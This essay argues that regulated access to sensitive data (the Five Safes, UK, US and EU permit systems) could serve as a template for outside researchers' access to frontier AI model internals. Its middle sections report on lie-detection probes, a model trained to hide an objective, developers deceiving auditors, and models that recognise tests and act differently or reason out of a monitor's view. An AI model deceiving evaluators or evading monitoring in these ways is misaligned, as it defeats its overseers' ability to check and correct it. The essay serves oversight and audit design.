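# Independent oversight of sensitive data as a template for outside researchers' access to frontier AI models

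## Background: controlled access to sensitive data, and what lies inside an AI model

Controlled data access lets outside researchers study sensitive records, such as health files, tax returns and census forms, without taking them away. Several countries have written it into law. Outsiders also want to study the numbers inside frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time), but the companies that build these models will not hand the numbers over. Could a similar arrangement let outside researchers study them?

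At its simplest, the arrangement pairs control with supervision. Control falls to the holder of the data, or to an operator the holder trusts: let in named people, keep the data inside a closed computer system, log what the people do there. Supervision falls to a public body that answers to neither the holder nor the researchers and can refuse or withdraw access. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs a service of this kind. In July 2026 ONS counted 868 live projects on its Secure Research Service, 254 of them begun in the previous twelve months. The UK Statistics Authority accredited ONS to run the service, and the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* list the accredited projects with their researchers, the protected data they use and the computing environment they use it in. (The separation falls short of the ideal, since ONS became the Authority's own executive office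 in 2008.)

Developers control access to frontier models, mostly without supervision. Brundage and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion, and that evaluators rarely if ever see a model's internals. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) had already described developers as gatekeepers, free to favour research that suits their own priorities or threatens them less. It proposed that an independent body vet researchers and authorise their access to models and documents, which comes closest to data law's pairing of control with supervision. In an older proposal from Stanford, a review board could only make recommendations, so the company kept the final decision. Mozilla doubted that goodwill would be enough and thought a legal mandate might be necessary.

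### The Five Safes

People who run controlled access share a vocabulary for it called the Five Safes. At the start of 2003, the ONS board received a proposal for a virtual research centre where academics could analyse microdata (records on individual people or firms). The proposal included a framework with four headings: safe projects, safe people, safe settings and safe outputs. By 2008 ONS had added safe data so that the framework could also describe files it published openly, and in the early 2010s a researcher in New Zealand suggested the present name. This history comes from *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023). Felix Ritchie has written about the framework since its early years and is not a neutral source. The table gives Green and Ritchie's questions, slightly shortened, and the mechanism that puts each heading into practice.

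| Heading | Question to settle | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Do the users have the skills, and will they follow the procedures? | Admission: training and accreditation |
| Safe projects | Is this use lawful, ethical and of some public benefit? | Admission: review of the proposal, ending in a permit |
| Safe settings | Does the environment prevent misuse, and would anyone notice a mistake? | Secure research environment and access logs |
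| Safe outputs | Could the results give away something confidential? | Output check |
| Safe data | Is the level of detail right for the project? | Removal of names and other detail; for a model, the choice of which internals to show |

The headings are scales, though the word "safe" misleads many readers about this, and a data holder can relax one if it tightens another. Green and Ritchie compare three releases of the same dataset. If the holder puts it on the open internet, nothing else protects it, so the holder anonymises it fully. If users download it under a licence, the holder still removes some detail, such as geography, but also has some control over who the users are. In a secure facility, the holder removes little more than names, because compulsory training, an isolated system and a manual check of every output provide the other protection. Ritchie has suggested deciding how detailed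 the data should be last, once the holder knows who wants it, for what, and how they will reach it. The Digital Economy Act 2017, the British statute behind much of this research, works roughly that way. It sets up accreditation for people, projects, settings and outputs, which leaves the data to be settled.

That flexibility matters a lot for AI models. A statistician can replace a postcode with a region and still have a useful dataset, but blurring the numbers inside a model would give researchers a different model to study. A company can show them fewer of the numbers. Apart from that, nearly all the protection has to come from the other four headings.

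Bailie and Gong (2025) point out in *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* that any project using sensitive data involves two separate releases, first of the data to the researchers and later of the findings to the public. In a secure facility, researchers apply once to see the data and again to publish, and approval of the first request does not guarantee approval of the second. The same would hold for a team that had examined a model's internals and then wanted to publish a graph of them.

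Bailie and Gong also identify gaps in the framework. The data holder assesses the safety of its own release, and no heading covers who checks the holder or what happens if it refuses everyone. Green and Ritchie concede that a careless plan can touch all five headings, and they mention a British government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. In the UK, statute and other bodies supply what the framework lacks. ONS policy leaves each decision to a designated person or panel, which is the Research Accreditation Panel for requests under the 2017 act. In *Building confidence in the handling and use of data*, the Office for Statistics Regulation expects producers of statistics to publish their safeguards so that others can scrutinise them. An AI company that adopted the Five Safes would therefore have a decent checklist for controlling access,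 but no supervisor and no duty to admit anyone.

### What a model consists of

A frontier model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with code for combining them. Training sets the weights, and they hold everything the model has learned. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta lets anyone download, has about 70 billion of them. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can run or alter it without the company's help or knowledge.

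Activations are the intermediate results a model computes while processing text. When someone types a question, the software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and passes the rows through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the rows with its own weights to produce new rows for the next layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, each row contains 8,192 numbers. The model computes new activations for every question using the same weights. After the last layer, it produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities and picks a token. Ordinary users see only the tokens, not the activations or logits.

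During training, software measures the error L in the model's output and calculates, for each weight w, how fast L would change if w changed slightly. That rate, ∂L/∂w, is the gradient. A basic training step replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and training repeats this step many times. After training, a researcher can also replace the error with another quantity and use gradients to find which inputs or activations affect it most.

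A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment. Companies save many during training and release few. An unreleased checkpoint may lack safety training that the public version will have, or it may be one the company never sells. A model's internals are its weights, activations, gradients and checkpoints, as opposed to the text it returns.

### Three levels of access

Researchers call access black-box when an outsider sees only outputs, grey-box when the outsider sees or changes some internals, and white-box when everything is open, including the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) turned these into three numbered levels because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. In May, a taskforce at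 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, adopted the levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported. The table follows the RUSI version.

| Level | Outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Final answers and refusals | None | None |
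| AL2, grey-box | Also logits and the raw chain of thought | Selected activations, limited information on architecture | Fine-tuning |
| AL3, white-box | Everything | All weights, activations and internal states, full architecture | Full write access |

The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Fine-tuning is further training on examples the evaluator supplies. The access levels also cover documents, from basic descriptions at AL1 to the training data at AL3. Charnock and colleagues also set a minimum length of access, which is 20 business days at AL1 and AL2 and longer at AL3. They note that two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

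The two versions place some items at different levels. In the January paper, Charnock and colleagues describe looking at "inner neuron activations" as grey-box access, but they leave activations off their AL2 list and include them only at AL3. The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues puts selected activations at AL2. It also puts the raw chain of thought at AL2, while the January paper puts it at AL1. Querying an unreleased checkpoint sounds like a large concession, but the January paper counts it as AL1. A permit that specified only "AL2" would therefore be ambiguous, so it would have to list the items it covers.

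The numbered levels also tend to hide the difference between reading a model's internals and changing them. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, had separated inspecting a model from fine-tuning it, and the RUSI study lists read and write access in separate rows. Reading activations leaves the model unchanged, and changing them during a run affects only that run, but changed weights stay changed in that copy until somebody restores them. Hurel and colleagues rate write access as the riskiest kind overall because it allows tampering with the model's behaviour, though they also see a high risk of theft where outsiders can read the weights. But AL2 combines some read access with fine-tuning. A team that wants extensive read access and no write access fits neither AL2 nor AL3, and a holder that grants only the access people need would have to write that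 team's permit from scratch.

Deeper access helps evaluators find things, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

### A probe for lying

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a probe, a small classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, can detect lying in a checkpoint that a company has not released. The team must first define lying, since a model can be wrong without lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to deceive. To establish what the model consistently says, they asked each question five times and kept only the questions on which the assistant's answers agreed with the facts.

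The probe itself is cheap. The team records the activations at one layer while the model answers, and averages them over the tokens of the answer to get a single row of numbers, z. It then needs a direction d along which lies and honest answers separate. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, got one without any labelled lies. They had models play deceptive roles and honest roles, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. The score of a new answer is

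s = z · d / ‖d‖

which is one multiplication per number in the row, followed by a sum. A high score suggests a lie, and the team picks the threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. All of this takes read access only. Al Zami and colleagues also ran a small test in which they pushed a model's activations along such a direction, which made it disclose a hidden fact less often, and for that a team would need permission to write.

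The team would mainly publish two kinds of number. One is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random lie above a random honest answer, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The other is the share of lies caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, which can look much worse. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and 18.9% at 1%. The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, a closed model. The researchers took the activations from GLM-4.7-Flash, an openly available model, by running Gemini's transcripts through it. The probe therefore detected what GLM-4.7-Flash computed while reading the text, not what Gemini computed while producing it.

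Results on models whose weights anyone can download give no strong reason for confidence either. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors on four models, and none caught half of the lies on any model at a 1% false-alarm rate. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one of three tests of whether it relied on spurious cues, such as whether an answer obeyed a formatting instruction. A probe might do better or worse on a frontier checkpoint, but nobody outside the company can find out without the checkpoint's activations.

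The team needs to send the checkpoint several thousand prompts, read the activations at a handful of layers, keep access to the same checkpoint until the work is done, and publish the result whatever it is. It does not need to copy or change the weights. The company fears that the weights will leak anyway, or that the activations will help a rival reconstruct the model's design (the length of each row already reveals the model's width). It also fears a headline saying that a product it has not yet announced lies.

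## What access to internals lets researchers find

A company takes a risk when it shows outsiders its model's activations, and this makes sense only if the activations reveal information that the model's answers do not. They clearly do for some questions, but for others a researcher with an ordinary account and a budget for queries would learn about as much.

### The argument before anyone measured it

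In 2023 Bucknall and Trager studied what access researchers needed by interviewing 12 researchers and reviewing the access used in 66 AI safety papers, sorted by topic. Of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), none relied only on a company's API, the interface through which programs send a model prompts and receive answers. Fourteen examined models that the researchers or their employers had built, nine used openly available models, and two combined sources. Evaluation papers needed less access, and five of the 15 used only an API, because evaluation then mostly meant asking a model questions and scoring the answers.

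The counts probably understate how much researchers outside the companies wanted to see internals, because people write the papers they can get access for. Only one of the 18 academic papers studied a model from the researchers' own institution, and seven interviewees, all academics, said that access strongly influenced which projects they pursued.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits require access to a model's internals. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs matter and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The auditor also cannot study the model separately from any filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can patch the answers to them and leave the flaw in place. With internals, an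 auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it does not normally show.

Casper and colleagues also described "de facto white-box" access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. According to their table of audit techniques, it otherwise allows everything that full white-box access does. They treated access to documents and training data as separate, since an auditor who has all the weights still cannot inspect the data the model learned from.

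Their paper surveys arguments and techniques but doesn't establish how much more an auditor would find with access to internals. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access the necessary minimum. They saw advantages in it because it carries less risk for the company, works on any kind of model, and produces results faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The results are faithful only if the company passes on the model's real answers and the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

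### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later studied the dispute quantitatively in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They built simulated auditors, each a small neural network that learns one audit task from labelled examples. They varied how much of the model each auditor could see (the answer, then the logits or a summary of the probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time from the output end), how many queries it got, and how large it was. They ran every combination 64 times. The scores are lower bounds, because a better-designed auditor might score higher with the same resources.

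One task was to estimate a fairness gap, meaning how far a model's average prediction differs between two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person x, A marks the group, and E is the average. The models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on synthetic data. More queries cut the estimate's error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger auditors, and making the auditor larger cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising, since the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and anyone who collects enough of them can estimate it.

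Internals mattered much more when the developer cheated. In the manipulation task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to flip the answer while looking plausible. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50 however many queries it made. Averaged over all amounts of data and auditor sizes, access to the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With all of these, the auditor reached about 0.69, which is still poor detection.

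The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs each. A language model's answer usually shows which question it is answering, so an auditor could easily spot a swap this crude from outputs alone. The experiment does not cover subtler tactics a company could use, such as quietly giving auditors a better-behaved version of the model.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. An instruction hidden from the auditor told the model to be truthful or to deceive, and the auditor had to pick out the lies. The table gives average AUROC. The top left figure is inferred from the gain of about 0.17 that Goyal and colleagues report for extra data.

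| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, thirty times as much data did not make up for one missing layer. But nearly all of the benefit came from that layer, the one closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor 25 times larger gained at most 0.035. In Mistral's model, by contrast, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could replace them.

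The comparison probably overstates the advantage of access to internals. The auditor without hidden layers received the text only as a compressed count of word pieces, so it could not really read the reply. A capable language model given the same transcript might do better. Goyal and colleagues cite a benchmark by Parrack and colleagues in which probes on activations only slightly outperformed black-box detectors.

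Probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, such as denying knowledge to a user who has announced a harmful purpose. With every layer and all the data, average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. When the lie was choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions, probes on Llama and Mistral did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47). Adding transcripts of the original kind of lie made detection of new kinds slightly worse on average, and adding layers made it worse for some kinds. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes were learning features peculiar to a model instructed to deceive. If so, a team looking for lies in a new model would gain little from access to additional layers and probably more from labelled examples of the lies it cares about.

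### Finding a hidden objective

Sometimes an auditor has no labelled examples, only a model that behaves oddly. Marks and colleagues simulated this in a 2025 "auditing game". They trained a variant of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. These included favouring chocolate in recipes and disfavouring recommendations to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. Teams then had to find the common cause of its odd behaviour. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found it, but the team limited to an API did not.

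Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, say that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on the training data, which suggests that the weights alone do not explain them. They had AI agents audit the same model and gave some of them a new tool that turns activations into text.

The tool, a natural language autoencoder or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation h into a short text, and the other uses only that text to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training makes the average of

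‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible, so the text has to carry whatever the second copy needs to rebuild h. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers got readable text by first training both copies on summaries of ordinary documents.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA but no access to training data found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% without the NLA. The NLA helped, but the agents still failed most of the time, and Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment. Agents that could search the pretraining text often searched for "reward model", found the fictitious study almost immediately, and got no benefit from the NLA.

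For this puzzle, training data helped more than internals. Anthropic points out that in a real audit the documents responsible might be rare, or no specific documents might be responsible. Activations would then be more promising. But building an NLA requires far more access than building a probe, because researchers need the model's weights to train two copies of it. They also have to choose the right layer. The NLA that worked read a layer just before the model's midpoint, while NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

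### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use and adjust its behaviour. It undermines the advantage that Cen and Alur saw in black-box results, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will still pass.

Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that a scenario looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators cannot deal with this from outputs alone. Apollo evaluates models for the frontier companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. An evaluator who can read the reasoning can count such remarks, but has to intervene to find out whether they affect the model's behavior. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing remarks about tests raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%,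 and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Reading the chain of thought also misses what the model does not write down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, which found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5% and spoken awareness at 0.8%. In a test of destructive actions while coding, NLA readings of Claude Opus 4.6 showed signs of this awareness 16% of the time, though the model never voiced a suspicion. The figure was 26% of problems on a popular coding benchmark, and Anthropic found it was under 1% in ordinary conversations.

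Nobody can observe directly whether a model takes something for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the readings indirectly. When they pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with tests, the readings rose or fell accordingly. When they rewrote test prompts to look more natural, the readings tended to fall, though several of the differences were within noise. The percentages mean little as absolute numbers, because the method flags a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens produces a suspicious explanation. In a blackmail scenario, the method caught fewer cases than the model's written remarks revealed.

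The rewriting experiment suggests making tests more realistic, which requires no access to internals, but an evaluator without activations would struggle to know whether the rewriting had worked. The evaluator could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question may prompt the model to work out something it had not considered earlier, and that a deceptive model may not answer honestly. The second objection seems hard to get around, since deceptive models are the ones evaluators worry about most.

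Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, fine-tuning, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company's own staff can reduce test-related activity inside the model, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent control. It calls all this white-box access, but most of it is only AL2 on the RUSI scale. The control over internal activity goes beyond AL2, though outsiders could use it without holding the weights.

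Researchers will need access to activations more if models do more of their reasoning silently. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based partly on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many AI monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

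NLAs show why caution is sensible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, and sometimes quote phrases that never appeared in it. A reader can catch these errors by checking the transcript, but can't check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning that way. The researchers recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens and then confirming them by another method. NLAs also take a lot of compute, since they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation.

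This unreliability matters less in research than in a monitor used as a safeguard, because researchers can treat a doubtful result as a lead and check it before publishing. Outside researchers could also help measure how often the tools are wrong, but they need access to the models that companies use the tools on.

### How much access each question needs

| Question | Least access with good evidence behind it | What else it takes |
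|---|---|---|
| Do predictions differ between groups? | Outputs | Many queries |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer? | Logits and several layers (shown only on small classifiers) | About 100 queries per model |
| Is this answer a lie? | Activations at one layer | Labelled examples of the same kind of lie |
| Does the model recognise tests? | Raw chain of thought, plus activations for what it leaves unwritten | Ordinary conversations for comparison |
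| What hidden objective explains odd behaviour? | Training data, or activations and an NLA | Repeated attempts, if using the NLA |

Outsiders don't need to take a copy of the weights to answer any of these questions. Training a probe may require even less access than the table suggests, because, as Bucknall and Trager noted, a researcher can do it without seeing the activation values the probe learns from. Explaining an entire network would require more access, but Anthropic's team has moved away from that goal, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team.

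The NLA is harder to open to outside researchers because someone has to train it from the model's weights. The company could train it and let outsiders query the result, but they would then be studying the company's model with a tool the company built. Otherwise, they would have to train their own NLA on the company's machines, with enough computing time to run two extra copies of a frontier model.

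## How researchers and projects are admitted

Before a researcher can open a protected dataset, somebody has to approve the researcher, the project and usually the computer system. The UK, the United States and the European Union ask applicants for much the same things. They differ mostly over whether the organisation holding the data can refuse access, which would matter a great deal if that organisation were an AI company.

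### The United Kingdom

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share de-identified records for research in the public interest, except records they hold to provide health services or adult social care. Accreditation is required for researchers, their projects and the processors, which prepare the data or run the secure environments. In its consultation on new accreditation criteria, *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), the UK Statistics Authority counted more than 6,400 accredited researchers, 12 environments and nearly 1,300 projects.

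Researchers are accredited individually by showing suitable qualifications or experience, and they may have to pass a course on using data safely. For each project, the team submits a form to the environment where it wants to work, which forwards it to the Research Accreditation Panel. Three panel members, at least one of them independent, consider the application by correspondence. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, the research must be lawful, ethical, transparent and in the public interest, the data must suit the question, and everyone on the team must be accredited. The guidance sets no deadline for the decision.

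A team that the panel approves may still be denied the data, because the data's owner must also agree and can refuse at its discretion. Under the same rules, an AI company could turn down a project after the panel had approved it.

Researchers who unlawfully disclose personal information they received under the act commit a criminal offence, and the UK Statistics Authority can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. Under the criteria it proposed in July 2026, appeals would go to the Authority itself. To show competence, applicants would need either a degree that included research methods or two years of applied research experience. Accreditation would last five years by default. People still learning the skills could work under a fully accredited researcher who takes responsibility for them. Anyone who wants to see the data to review a paper before publication would also need accreditation.

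### The United States

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) are secure rooms, mostly on university campuses and in Federal Reserve Banks, where researchers analyse confidential data from the Census Bureau and other agencies. To work in one, a researcher needs an approved project and Special Sworn Status, which carries the same penalties for disclosure that Census Bureau employees face.

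Admission starts with the project. At least two subject experts review the proposal, and other staff check policy, confidentiality and whether the data exist, all within twelve weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* lists seven criteria. The work must have a statistical purpose, comply with the law, need data that the public files lack, be feasible, protect respondents' identities and preserve public trust. It must also benefit the Bureau in at least one of thirteen ways.

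Applicants then go through a background investigation, which includes fingerprinting, an interview, and a history of their homes, jobs and foreign travel. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency does the final review. Applicants must belong to a US institution and have lived in the US for 36 of the previous 60 months, and they can't work on the project from abroad.

Sworn researchers must keep the data confidential for life. *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) of the FSRDC network puts the maximum penalty for disclosure at a $250,000 fine and five years in prison. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Census Bureau Data* (2025) that the confidentiality statute sets the fine at $5,000, though a general law on federal fines may override that amount.

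The Bureau holds the data and also decides who sees them. According to its handbook, nobody has a right to appointment, and the Bureau swears researchers in to further its own agenda. That is tolerable for a statistical office whose job is to inform the public, but an AI company that followed the same rule would admit only research it found useful, which is roughly the gatekeeping that Mozilla complained about.

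### The European Union

The European Health Data Space Regulation, which the European Union adopted in February 2025, moves the decision about access from the data holder to a public authority. Each member state designates a health data access body, to which any person or organisation may apply. The chapter on research and other secondary uses applies from 26 March 2029, and from 26 March 2031 for some categories of data, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

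Applicants name the people who will see the data and explain the purpose, the expected benefit, the data they need and for how long, the safeguards, and the computing resources. They have to justify any request for data that anonymisation has not made safe. The access body then checks that

- the purpose is one the regulation allows, such as scientific research in health;
- the data are necessary and proportionate to it;
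- the applicant has the right expertise;
- the safeguards protect patients and also the holder's interests;
- the processing complies with data protection law and any national ethics rules.

The body that issues permits must also consider risks to defence and public security. If the application meets the criteria and the safeguards sufficiently reduce those risks, the body must issue a permit. Otherwise it must refuse and give reasons. A qualified applicant therefore has something close to a right to the data, which neither the British nor the American system offers.

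Users who break the rules can lose their permit and be excluded from the whole system for up to five years. For the worst breaches, such as taking personal data out of the secure environment or trying to identify patients, the maximum fine is €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

The regulation also has a compromise that might suit AI companies. The text published by the Council of the EU lets a member state designate a "trusted health data holder" with the expertise to judge applications. The holder assesses an application and proposes a decision within two months. The access body then decides within another two months and may ignore the proposal. Under a similar procedure, an AI company could explain what a request would reveal about its model but could not veto the request. The company would also learn the researchers' plans early and could patch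 the specific failures they meant to look for, so the panel would have to withhold the test questions.

### Waiting times and fees

Finland is the best guide to how the EU system may work in practice. Since 2019, its permit authority, Findata, has handled requests to combine health and social records from several registers. The Findata figures below come from *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a summary of Findata's annual review by Quantify Research, a company that itself applies for these permits. The American averages come from the *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) by the NCSES, the federal statistics centre that manages the common application form.

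| System | Wait | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Findata, 2024 | Median 82 days, fastest 10 | Decision only |
| US, data from one agency, 2025 | Average 53 days | Review of the application |
| US, data from several agencies, 2025 | Average 129 days | Review of the application |
| US Special Sworn Status | At least 3 to 4 months | Background check, after project approval |
| EU, from 2029 | 8 months, or 14 with every extension | Legal limits, from application to data |

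Decisions account for only part of the wait. At the average pace for a single agency, a new researcher in the US would spend five or six months on the review and the background check. The EU figure of eight months combines three for the permit, three for the holder to deliver the data and two for the access body to make them available, though the body can give itself longer for that last step.

Permit fees are modest, but special handling is expensive. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, charges €1,000 for a new research permit in 2026, or €150 for a thesis (Kela 2025). Statistics Finland's *Prices of user licences* lists fees from €400 for a minor change to €3,200 for a very complicated application. In the US, the health statistics agency charges at least $3,000 per project and may add $1,800 for sworn status, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* (2025). The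 Bureau does not charge researchers directly for its own data, though the centre that hosts them may. Linking a researcher's own records on individuals to the Bureau's data costs at least $25,000 per dataset. Work on a frontier model would probably follow the same pattern, with a low permit fee and a large bill for computing time and engineers.

Researchers and companies have complained about these systems for years. *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, by the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, reports that critics called the act unclear and hard to apply, and that legislators voted for a reform that covers applications, permits and costs. In Britain, the proposed criteria would require secure environments to set timescales for preparing data, opening access and checking outputs, and to monitor whether they meet them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Evidence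 Base in the UK* calls for a single gateway for research across government datasets.

The American reform has had more time to produce results. Congress required a common application in 2018, and in December 2022 one portal replaced separate procedures at 16 statistical agencies. The law also called for prompt decisions, published metrics and an appeals process. By the end of 2025 researchers had submitted 1,191 applications. Reviews of single-agency applications averaged 53 days in 2025, compared with 75 since launch, but multi-agency reviews got slower, averaging 129 days in 2025 compared with 115 since launch.

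Deadlines did not help applicants when agencies stopped work. NCSES reports that four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application windows or withdrew datasets from the catalogue during 2025. In June 2026, the SAP Portal's *Applicant User Guide* (2026) still carried a notice that the education statistics agency was neither accepting new applications nor reviewing old ones. A legal time limit needs a consequence for missing it, such as automatic referral to another decision-maker, and the common application apparently had none that was strong enough.

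### Criteria for studying a model

Most of the questions that data panels ask would also make sense for access to a model. Where a statistical office asks about experience with research methods, a model panel could ask about experience with probes or other interpretability methods. It shouldn't require experience with closed frontier models, because hardly anyone has it except people whom a company has already hired or let in. Work on open models is a fairer test, and British-style provisional accreditation would let students join a qualified team.

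The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, started asking about evaluators' qualifications in 2026. On 12 June, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announced an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators under the code of practice. The call sought people with a record of high-quality evaluations, including white-box ones, or of influential work on AI governance. The Commission posted no standards or results with it. The workshop dealt with evaluators whom companies engage and did not cover experts the Commission may appoint itself. Any resulting standard may help companies choose evaluators, but university teams would still have nowhere to apply for access.

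A public benefit requirement can also apply to AI model access if research must benefit the public rather than the holder. The British list of benefits includes providing evidence for public policy and challenging existing research, and a study of whether lie detectors work could do both. The American requirement that research benefit the data holder should not apply to AI model access.

Minimum necessary access may be the most useful rule to borrow. Under the EU regulation, researchers get anonymised data unless they show that it isn't enough. A panel for AI could likewise start with the least access, considering first whether an open model would answer the question, then outputs alone, then activations from a few layers. Goyal and colleagues found that one hidden layer gave most of the benefit for detecting lies, so a team that wanted every layer for that purpose would have to justify it.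 The regulation also lets applicants ask for a statistical answer without seeing the underlying data. Similarly, AI researchers could submit their analysis code and receive only the scores, which might satisfy many applicants.

Security vetting needs strengthening. The British criteria rely on training and a signed declaration, which seem weak protection against a foreign intelligence service that wants a model's weights. The American background check is closer to what a company would want, but its residency rule would exclude researchers who had recently moved to the country, and in AI that could be many capable people. A panel could reserve full vetting for access that makes theft of the weights possible, and use lighter checks for people who see only selected activations on someone else's machine.

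None of the three sets of criteria covers an applicant's ties to the holder's competitors. This hardly matters for a tax office, which has no competitors. EU access bodies must protect the trade secrets of private holders, but nobody has to disclose a job offer from a rival. A panel for AI would need to know about an applicant's employment, grants, shareholdings and job negotiations with any frontier developer. Money from the company under study matters as much as money from its competitors, since it may make a researcher reluctant to publish unfavourable findings. Barring everyone with a past connection would leave few experts, so disclosure, exclusion from particular projects and a waiting period before joining a rival seem more practical.

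Findings can also be dangerous in themselves. While a health study might expose a patient, a study of a model might show thousands of people how to switch off its safeguards. Under the proposed British criteria, the Authority could, in exceptional cases, let researchers publish late or omit details that would jeopardise the public benefit of the work, and the justification would appear in a public register. A similar rule could work for AI, as long as the panel decides when it applies and doesn't count embarrassment to the company as a danger. The EU regulation also has a useful rule for urgent discoveries. A researcher who learns something significant about a patient's health must tell the access body, which tells the data holder. A team that found a serious flaw in a model could report it the same way, well before the paper was ready.

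### Permits and the pace of new models

Companies replace their models within months, so a permit to study one model could arrive after its successor. The delay matters little for a study of whether probes still work as models grow, which can use an older checkpoint. But if a company is deciding whether to release a particular model next week, a panel that takes 82 days, or even 30, is too slow to approve evaluators. Evaluations for that decision need people who already have clearance and a working connection to the company's systems.

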